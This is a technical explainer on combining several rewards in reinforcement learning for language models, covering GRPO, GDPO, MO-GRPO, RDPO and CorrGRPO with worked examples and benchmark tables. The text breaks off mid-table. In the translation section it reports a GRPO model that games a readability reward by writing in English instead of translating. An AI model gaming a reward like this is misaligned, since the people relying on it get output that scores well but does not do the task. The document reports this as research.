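$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. At $w = 0.6$, A scores 0.6 and B and C each score 0.4, so the exponential factors are $e^6 \approx 403$ for A and $e^4 \approx 55$ for each of the others. A's probability is then $403/(403 + 55 + 55) \approx 0.79$.

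| Weight on detail | Best policy without the penalty | Probabilities of A, B, C with it (rounded) | Average rewards with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Any mixture of A and B | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.51 | Always A | 0.46, 0.38, 0.15 | (0.53, 0.44) |
| 0.60 | Always A | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | (0.83, 0.15) |

Changing the weight by 0.01 now changes the policy only slightly. But the policy loses some reward, since at equal weights it still gives C 16% of the time and averages 0.48 instead of 0.5.

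The change is more abrupt when $\beta$ is smaller. With equal reference probabilities, the odds of A against B are $e^{(2w-1)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are less extreme than 99 to 1 for $w$ between about 0.27 and 0.73. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value DeepSeek used for R1, that range shrinks to 0.498 to 0.502. With rewards on this scale, and if training reached the optimum, raising $w$ through that narrow range would again switch the model almost entirely from B to A.

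The optimum also depends on the reference model. If it gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the optimal policy at $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives C about 77% of the time. A fixed weighted sum can thus produce a policy that mostly gives the compromise, but only because closeness to the reference acts as a third objective.

Lu, Herman and Yu proved a general version of the smoothing result. They add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the policy's entropy, which is higher when its probabilities are more spread out. As the weights change, the best outcome then moves continuously and covers the whole front of the modified problem. Subtracting a KL penalty has the same effect, because it amounts to adding entropy plus a term linear in the probabilities.

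Experiments tested the idea on four simulated robots, with weights fairly close to equal. The new method learned faster than two earlier weighted-sum methods and performed better on all four robots. A version of one competing method, adapted to continuous movements, varied far more between runs. Of four strengths of the entropy term tested on one robot, the strongest made training steadier but lowered final performance.

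Lu and Jiang (2026) object in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that these guarantees rely on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. Their objection is strongest when the KL penalty is weak or absent, as in several training recipes that developers have published.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, prove that a language model policy that is optimal for one set of weights is nearly optimal for similar weights, with or without a KL penalty. Nearly optimal here means that the policy's weighted score is close to the best possible, but two policies with similar scores can behave very differently. For example, at $w = 0.51$ without a penalty, always giving A scores 0.51 and always giving B scores 0.49. Kim and colleagues also warn that a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about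 harmlessness may not get the intended behaviour from weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

### Models that cannot represent every policy

The convexity argument assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the set of outcomes it can reach might well not be convex.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that weighted sums can miss some trade-offs in a simple case: linear networks that predict several quantities from the same input through a shared hidden layer, with a separate output for each task. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks compete for it. With three tasks and one hidden unit, the possible results form four curved surfaces. In their example, the balanced solution lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet, and no weighted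 sum can reach it.

They then fitted 100,000 such models with random weights to three tasks from a robotics dataset. The results clustered around models that did well on only one or two tasks and left much of the centre of the front empty. Two specialised optimisers found balanced solutions there.

Hu and colleagues propose choosing at random between two networks, which fills in the dents in the trade-off curve, as it does for A and B. A single language model also samples its responses at random, but it may lack the capacity to imitate a mixture of two differently trained models.

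It is hard to say how much of this carries over to language models. Hu and colleagues' proof covers linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks, and they say it is unclear whether the results extend to non-linear networks. In their setting, the tasks conflict because the network has too few hidden units. With enough of them, it can do its best on every task at once, and any positive weights will lead to that solution. But if two rewards for a language model oppose each other, more capacity won't make one response both as detailed as A and as brief as B.

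Lu and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble in language models, arguing that sampling responses from a policy makes its average rewards highly non-convex in its parameters. That is plausible, but the set of reachable outcomes can still be convex. For example, suppose a policy with one parameter $\theta$ gives A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise. Each average reward is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, but the outcomes fill the straight line between A and B.

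A non-convex relationship makes optimisation harder. Training may stop at a solution that is merely Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small change to the parameters would, to a first approximation, improve every objective. If adaptive weights produce a better front than fixed weights in an experiment, they may only have helped training avoid a poor stopping point, so the result alone wouldn't prove that fixed weights can't reach the same front.

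### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the sum with a rule based on the objective that is furthest behind. The developer chooses an ideal value $z_i$ for each objective, usually slightly better than the best achievable, and training minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$T(v) = \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - v_i)$$

We approximate the ideal as (1, 1). With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so C is the best single response. It stays the best for any weight on detail between 0.375 and 0.625. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a classical theorem that covers dented fronts: an outcome minimises $T$ for some choice of weights exactly when it is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better on every objective.

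Here too, it matters whether the developer applies $T$ to average rewards or to single responses. With average rewards, the even mixture of A and B has a shortfall of 0.25 and beats C. For a general weight $w$, a policy that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise has weighted shortfalls of $w(1-p)$ and $(1-w)p$. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $p = w$. A weight of 0.6 therefore produces A 60% of the time, whereas a weighted sum without a KL penalty would produce A every time. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation largely because the weights give this control over the mixture.

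That version is harder to train because an average can't be computed from a single response. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the problem with two steps that earn rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0), and an ideal of (3, 3). Under their version of the formula, in which higher is better, the total gets a perfect score of 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. Qiu and colleagues work with averages by alternately updating the policy and a second set of weights, which shifts towards the objectives with the largest shortfalls.

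The maximum also has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal. On either side of it, only the objective that is further behind affects the update, so training can swing back and forth between objectives. On convex problems, getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum can take on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth function. Lin and colleagues smooth out the kink:

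$$T_\mu(v) = \mu \log \sum_i e^{\,w_i (z_i - v_i)/\mu}$$

Every objective now affects the update, and those with larger weighted shortfalls affect it more. The parameter $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. With equal weights and $\mu = 0.1$, C scores 0.37 and A and B each score 0.50, so C is still best (lower is better). With $\mu = 1$, C scores 0.99 and A and B each score 0.97, so C is no longer best. The ranking changes at a $\mu$ of about 0.61. As $\mu$ grows, the formula ranks outcomes more like a weighted sum does, and the dent becomes unreachable again. Lin and colleagues prove that under mild conditions every Pareto-optimal solution is reachable if $\mu$ is small enough, but the threshold depends on the problem.

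Although both Tchebycheff formulas can reach the whole front in theory, gradient training on either one guarantees only a Pareto-stationary solution. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of samples that a reinforcement-learning version needs to reach such a solution.

Lin and colleagues also compared the methods on three supervised image tasks, against training a separate model for each task. On average, the ordinary Tchebycheff rule did 5.7% worse than separate models, an equally weighted sum did 0.9% better, and the smooth Tchebycheff rule did 8.5% better. The gap between the two Tchebycheff rules is good evidence for smoothing, but the comparison with the weighted sum is weaker evidence because they didn't tune its weights.

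## Why can equal weights give unequal influence?

Under GRPO, a reward's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much it varies between the rollouts for a prompt. Correctness and brevity therefore usually have unequal influence even when each has a weight of 1.

Suppose ten rollouts answer the train question. Two are correct, so a correctness reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.4. A brevity reward gives 1.0 to five rollouts and 0.9 to the other five, so its standard deviation is 0.05. To see what GRPO does with the sum, write each reward as its group mean plus some number of standard deviations:

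$$r_{k,j} = \mu_k + \sigma_k z_{k,j}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group, and $z_{k,j}$ is how many standard deviations rollout $j$ lies above or below that mean. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes every $\mu_k$, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the combined score:

$$A_j = \frac{w_1\sigma_1 z_{1,j} + \dots + w_n\sigma_n z_{n,j}}{\sigma}$$

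The effective weight of reward $k$ is therefore $w_k\sigma_k$. With equal priority weights, correctness has 0.4/0.05 = 8 times the influence of brevity. Bai and colleagues derive the same result for an unweighted sum. Dividing by $\sigma$ can't equalize the rewards' influence, because it scales every reward's contribution by the same factor.

The ratio also differs between prompts. If five of the ten rollouts are correct, it is 10 to 1. If all ten are correct, only brevity varies, and GRPO scales its gap of 0.1 up to advantages of +1 and −1.

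Whether this unequal influence is a distortion depends on what the developer means by a weight. Equal weights on the raw rewards make a correct answer worth 1 and a slightly shorter one worth 0.1, and GRPO keeps that ratio when it ranks the rollouts in a group. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that on this reading there is nothing to correct. That is reasonable when the units mean something, such as the share of tests a program passes. It is harder to defend for learned reward models, because the spread of their scores depends on their training data, so a developer who adds two of them sets the effective weights more or less by accident.

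### A translation model that stopped translating

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure influence as the correlation between a reward and the advantage. For an unweighted sum under GRPO, with a very large group, they prove that

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. In the example, that gives 0.99 for correctness and 0.12 for brevity.

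The covariance term can even reverse a reward's influence. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer, so that the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5. Their covariance is then −0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.01, and the numerator for brevity is 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075. Because this is negative, the update on balance favours longer answers, even though brevity has a positive weight.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, using three models with about 3 billion parameters each. One reward, BLEURT, is a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference. The other, jReadability, rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. In the training curves they show, readability varied more between rollouts than BLEURT did. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, a test that training did not optimise.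 The results for the Llama model were the most striking:

| Training method | BLEURT | Readability | Judge prefers it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in another language. In one example it answered with a simpler English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. For Chinese, the share of outputs in another language similarly rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO.

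MO-GRPO centres and scales each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ rewards, or 0.71 for two. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a constant to it no longer changes how the method ranks rollouts. With MO-GRPO, only 5.6% of the outputs on the Chinese task were in another language.

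Simpler fixes worked nearly as well, however. Adding a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese cut the share of such output to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred the two models to the untrained one at similar rates, 71.5% and 74.0%. On the Japanese task, estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older data, and keeping them fixed also prevented the hacking, with only slightly worse results than MO-GRPO. So a sensible fixed scale seems to matter more than recalculating the scale for every group, though the fixed scale needs a separate pass over the data and may not suit texts from other domains.

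Their experiment on general instructions is less persuasive. One reward came from a preference model that tends to favour long answers, and the other scored how close an answer stayed to a reference length. GRPO raised the first reward and lowered the second. MO-GRPO left both almost where they started, which the researchers count as a success because the rewards conflict. The result could equally mean that the model learned very little.

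### Different rewards with identical advantages

Liu and colleagues criticise GRPO for a different reason. They take two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one reward, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the second rollout earns both rewards, and the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases:

- The totals (0, 1) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, dividing by $G-1$ as Liu and colleagues do. The advantages are (−0.71, 0.71).
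- The totals (0, 2) have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The advantages are again (−0.71, 0.71).

With two rollouts, normalisation removes the size of the gap between the scores and keeps only its sign, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Liu and colleagues argue that scores of (0, 2) should produce a stronger update than (0, 1), because the better rollout succeeded on both objectives.

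The alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately. In the (0, 1) group, one reward contributes (−0.71, 0.71) and the other contributes nothing because it doesn't vary. In the (0, 2) group, both contribute (−0.71, 0.71), for a total of (−1.41, 1.41).

Summing first also loses information within a group. Any two rollouts with the same total get the same advantage under GRPO, however they earned it, as *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves. Take four rollouts with equal weights on correctness and brevity. One is correct but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long:

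| Rollout | Total reward | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, short (two of these) | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

These figures are calculated by dividing by $G$. Separate normalisation puts the correct answer ahead because it gives rarer successes a higher normalised reward, and only one of the four rollouts was correct, while two were short.

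Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three rollouts in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. They write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, which is true for each reward alone. But the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

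Liu and colleagues also count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce. GDPO produces more, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts or rewards. *LightningRL* (2026), which trained a model to be both accurate and fast, reports that normalising the rewards separately left fewer pairs of rollouts with nearly equal advantages. But a method could produce many distinct values and still rank the rollouts badly, so the evidence for GDPO has to come from how well the trained models perform.

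### How GDPO works

GDPO computes the advantages in three steps. For each prompt, it normalises every reward within the group:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

It then applies the priority weights and adds:

$$S_j = w_1 A_{1,j} + \dots + w_n A_{n,j}$$

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{S_j - m}{d + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The first two steps are those of MO-GRPO with weights added. The last step keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards, since the sum of four uncorrelated normalised rewards has twice the standard deviation of a single one. It divides the sums in every group by the same number, so the (0, 2) group still gets a stronger update than the (0, 1) group. Without this step, some of Liu and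 colleagues' runs failed to converge.

Normalising each reward separately changes how much the raw rewards count relative to each other. Olaleye and colleagues show that, with the means and standard deviations treated as constants, GDPO gives reward $k$ a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt. If half of the ten rollouts are correct and the brevity reward is still either 1.0 or 0.9, a correct answer gets +1 for correctness and a short one gets +1 for brevity. A correct answer that is slightly too long now scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer. A developer who gave brevity a narrow range so that it would only break ties no longer gets that effect, and needs to lower its weight instead.

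### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model for 100 steps on 4,000 examples with four rollouts per question, and repeated every run five times. They used two rewards, one for format (0 or 1) and one for correctness (−3 to 3). They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for using external tools.

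| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was better on both measures for both models, and the results are more convincing than most in the field because they come from five runs. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, left the smaller model unable to produce the format at all. But the rewards have very different ranges, and the comparison doesn't include GRPO with the correctness reward scaled down to match, so it's hard to tell how much of GDPO's lead that simple change would have removed.

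The mathematics experiment avoids that problem because both rewards were 0 or 1, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. In testing, they allowed up to 32,000 tokens and averaged over 16 answers to each question. These are the results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition:

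| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

"Untrained" here means before this round of training. GDPO beat GRPO by 6.3, 2.9 and 2.3 points, and its models broke the length limit less often. But all three models were less accurate on AIME after GDPO training than before it. Their answers also became much shorter, which may well be worth the loss in accuracy.

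On four easier or broader sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all four with the smallest model. With the other two models, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO in about half the comparisons, and GDPO had a clearer advantage in length than in accuracy. In a coding experiment with three rewards, the two methods' pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points on every benchmark, but the models trained with GDPO wrote fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile, and fewer overlong responses.

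The arithmetic suggests why GDPO enforced the length limit so well. Nearly all responses soon met the limit, so the length reward had almost stopped varying (it was saturated). If one rollout in 16 is too long, GDPO's separate normalisation gives that rollout a length advantage of about −3.9 before the batch step. Under GRPO, length contributes only about −1.7 to that rollout's advantage if half of the rollouts are correct and length is unrelated to correctness. GDPO therefore penalises rare violations more heavily, which is useful when the violations are real but causes trouble when the reward is noisy.

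### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

Normalising each reward separately does not correct for overlap between them. Suppose a developer already rewards correctness and using few tokens, then adds a reward for using few sentences. If the two length rewards always have the same normalised value, the sum counts that value twice, so brevity has twice the effective weight of correctness even though all three weights are equal.

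Partial overlap has a milder version of this effect. Olaleye and colleagues show that the covariance between a normalised reward and the weighted sum is

$$w_k + \sum_{i \ne k} w_i\,\rho_{ik}$$

where $\rho_{ik}$ is the correlation between rewards $i$ and $k$. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for length and a correlation of 0.5, the covariances are 1.15 and 0.80. The developer asked for a ratio of more than 3 to 1 and got less than 1.5 to 1. In tool-calling runs with two, three and four rewards, Olaleye and colleagues estimated that such overlap would account for 34%, 49% and 57% of the variance of a plain sum of rewards normalised across the batch.

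Skewed rewards can also concentrate influence in a few rollouts. If one rollout in 16 is correct, it gets a normalised advantage of about +3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, so the correct rollout carries half of the total absolute advantage. The same happens when a reward model gives a single response an extreme score. Bai and colleagues found that such concentration was common under GDPO in their training mixture, so a few rollouts could drive an update. This may be what the developer wants for a correctness reward, since the one correct solution is the most informative rollout, but it's more worrying when the extreme score is an error.

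The most serious weakness of normalisation is probably that it amplifies noise. Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Normalisation turns these into −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same values it would give for 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If the reward model can't reliably detect differences of 0.001, noise affects the update as much as a real difference in quality would. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) documents this in a search task, where many groups had very little spread and GRPO stretched values below 0.02 to 1.

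Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower bound on the damage. For a given prompt, the mean squared error of GRPO's estimated update is at least proportional to

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{variance of the reward}}$$

Halving the variance of the reward doubles this minimum error if the noise stays the same. Sampling more rollouts reduces it but uses more compute.

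The noise has to come from somewhere, so an exact rule-based reward is much safer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free. Even with exact rewards, the division shifts effort between prompts. For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate $p$, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight on a small improvement as

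$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately, so if half of the rollouts are correct and 95% are short, a small gain in brevity counts 2.3 times as much as an equal gain in correctness.

GRPO on a combined score also enlarges noise, but only when the whole score barely varies. If correctness varies a lot, a nearly constant style reward adds almost nothing. GDPO instead scales up the style reward until it has the same spread as correctness. This assumes that each reward's differences are equally reliable on every prompt, and with learned rewards they often won't be.

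### RDPO: quantiles and whitening

Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO), the method that Bai and colleagues used for Meituan's LongCat-Flash, addresses skew and overlap. It replaces GDPO's normalisation with one based on the gaps between neighbouring scores:

1. Sort the group's scores on one reward and measure the gap between each score and the next.
2. Compress each gap with $\log(1 + \text{gap}/c)$, where $c$ depends on that reward's typical spread across the batch. Small gaps keep roughly their relative sizes, and huge ones shrink.
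3. Place the rollouts between 0 and 1, spaced in proportion to the compressed gaps.
4. Treat each position as a percentile of a normal distribution and look up the corresponding value.

For the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0, ordinary normalisation gives advantages of −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and +1.73. The three low scores become almost indistinguishable, and the outlier has half of the total absolute advantage. With $c$ = 0.1 and positions running from 0.05 to 0.95, RDPO's method gives −1.64, −0.96, −0.56 and +1.64. This reduces the outlier's share to 34% and separates the three low scores more clearly.

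RDPO then reduces the overlap by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the normalised rewards uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If $\mathbf{A}$ is one rollout's list of normalised rewards and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the whitened list is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{A}$. Bai and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ with a running average over training and treat each kind of task separately. They then sum the whitened values and normalise across the batch, as in GDPO.

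In the example with two length rewards, suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and are uncorrelated with correctness. Before whitening, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.95, compared with 1 for correctness. Whitening multiplies each one's weight in the sum by $1/\sqrt{1+0.9}$, about 0.73, which lowers the sum's standard deviation to 1.41. This reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it, because whitening treats the two as separate objectives.

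If a task has two equally weighted rewards of equal variance, whitening multiplies both by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This changes the strength of the task's updates relative to other tasks, but not the balance between the two rewards. General writing is the only task in LongCat-Flash's mixture with more than two rewards, so whitening could do little to rebalance rewards in the other tasks unless their variances still differed after normalisation.

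Bai and colleagues tested the parts of RDPO on a smaller model. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, GDPO scored 78.6. The new normalisation alone raised this to 81.7, whitening alone to 81.3, and both together to 83.6. On creative writing prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark, each part alone improved on GDPO's 24.0, but the two together scored 21.5, well below the model's score of 30.1 before reinforcement learning.

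For LongCat-Flash itself, they compared RDPO with GRPO but not with GDPO:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, explicit instructions | 86.1% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| WritingBench | 83.2% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 70.6% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 49.4% | 65.8% | 76.1% |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 78.3% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
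| GPQA, science questions | 66.4% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| HumanEval+, coding | 92.7% | 89.0% | 91.5% |

RDPO's gains on ArenaHard are large and come from a production-scale run, but mathematics and coding changed little. Since GRPO added the raw rewards, some or all of the improvement could come from putting them on a common scale, which GDPO would also have done. The results support RDPO's whole recipe over a raw sum but provide little evidence about the effect of whitening alone.

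Whitening also has a danger of its own when the priority weights differ. Olaleye and colleagues studied a similar method, which normalises rewards across the batch and then whitens them. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, they prove that whitening gives the one with the smaller weight a negative effective weight whenever the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run with those weights, correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and training lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calling with three or four rewards, their method got almost 4% more training reward than GDPO, but its accuracy on new examples was slightly lower.

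### CorrGRPO's change to the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the raw weighted sum and change only what GRPO divides it by. GRPO's denominator is the standard deviation of the total, whose square is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the weighted rewards. A reward with a large scale dominates that sum. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation:

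$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

Each reward that varies counts as 1 with itself, and each pair of rewards adds twice its correlation.

One example comparing GRPO with CorrGRPO has three rewards. Two are small in scale and have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. The third has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them, but its variance makes up 91% of the total under GRPO's formula. GRPO divides by about 3.94 and CorrGRPO by about 2.32, so CorrGRPO's advantages are 1.7 times as large for every rollout in the group.

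All the advantages in a group change by the same positive factor, so the balance between the rewards stays the same. The third reward's standard deviation is about nine times that of either small one, and its effective weight is also about nine times theirs, both before and after the change. An appendix to *CorrGRPO* proves in general that, for each group, the part of the update that comes from the rewards keeps its direction and changes only in size. The method can shift training towards some prompts and away from others, but it can't correct the 8-to-1 imbalance between correctness and brevity.

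*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result differently. It normalises each reward separately, then weights it in proportion to its standard deviation so that nearly constant rewards count for less. Multiplying by the standard deviation undoes the normalisation, leaving GRPO's centred sum with a different denominator. This limits the noise problem but brings back the imbalance in scale.

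CorrGRPO's reported gains are still substantial on some benchmarks. For coding, Hu, Jing and colleagues combined seven rewards, including ones for code that runs, passes every test and runs quickly. They trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With CorrGRPO, the largest solved 24.1% of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. However, a smaller share of its programs ran without errors than with either of the other methods. On API-Bank, a benchmark for tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 1.1 to 3.9 points across three models.

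They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 60.1% under GRPO to 89.6%, while one with 8 billion fell from 80.3% to 79.6%.

These gains can't come from a better balance of rewards within each group, so they must come from the size of the updates. When only one reward varies, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1, apart from the small constant, and the method reduces to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The main comparisons leave out that simpler method, so it's unclear whether the correlations help or whether removing the division is enough.

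## What goes wrong when objectives are learned at different speeds?

The balance between rewards also shifts during training, because the policy satisfies some objectives sooner than others. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "asynchronous reward learning". The phrase is slightly misleading because the rewards usually don't learn. Rules stay the same, and developers normally freeze a reward model or an AI judge before reinforcement learning starts, so when a reward curve rises, the policy has changed.

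Eventually one reward saturates, meaning that it nearly stops rising and varies little between rollouts. He et al. argue that its remaining variation is mostly noise, and that fixed weights let this noise interfere with objectives the policy is still learning. The difference in learning speed is well documented, but the claim about noise is harder to establish.

### What the training curves show

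He and colleagues used GRPO with equal reward weights to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues had used for GDPO. The correctness reward rose steeply and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise, then climbed, and levelled off much later.

The model learned to pick the right tool before it learned to fill in a template, probably partly because it rarely produced the correct format at the start. Liu and colleagues found that before training, the same model got the format right in only 4.7% of benchmark responses, compared with 58.4% for the 3-billion-parameter version. At a rate of 4.7%, about 82% of groups of four contain no correctly formatted response, so the format reward contributes nothing to the update from those groups. The correctness reward gives partial credit, so it can distinguish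 between most attempts from the start.

In mathematics, models learned the length constraint before correctness. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 of the 500 steps, under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness dipped over the same period and then recovered, more fully under GDPO. A model can meet the length constraint on every problem by stopping earlier, but it has to reason correctly about each problem to solve it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, which made most of its gains in correctness only once the length reward was close to its maximum.

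Lowering the weight on the easier objective doesn't reliably slow its learning. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one objective at a time. The model gave its shortest answers at about step 165 when trained only for conciseness, and reached its best clarity score after step 240 when trained only for clarity. When they trained it on accuracy, conciseness and clarity together with adaptive weights, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing. They take this as a sign that accuracy needs continual learning. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the weights also depend on how much the objectives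 help each other.

The idea of saturation doesn't fit their conciseness reward neatly, because the reward will keep varying after the model has stopped getting more concise. It compares each response with the average length of earlier ones, so the standard gets stricter as the model's answers get shorter. Even when the answers stop getting shorter, many will still be longer than average.

The speed also depends on the model and on chance. Clarity took longer to learn than conciseness on Qwen3-8B, but it quickly neared its maximum on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Lu and colleagues found that, with REINFORCE and a constant learning rate, the learning speeds of conciseness and clarity varied widely between runs with identical settings. They repeated those runs three times and reported the fastest.

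Some pairs of objectives improve together. When He and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, with an AI judge scoring quality and conciseness, both scores kept rising throughout training. Their adaptive weights still helped, so reducing noise from a saturated reward can't be the only reason the method works.

A reward curve can flatten before the policy has mastered the objective. In the tool-calling run, the correctness reward levelled off early, yet the GRPO-trained model scored only 32.6% on the Berkeley benchmark, up from 31.3% before training, and 2.3% on its multi-turn tasks.

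### Four rollouts with one saturated reward

He et al. illustrate the problem with a group of four rollouts. The first reward is saturated, and they treat its remaining variation as noise. The policy has just begun to earn the second reward.

| Rollout | Saturated reward | New reward | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0 |
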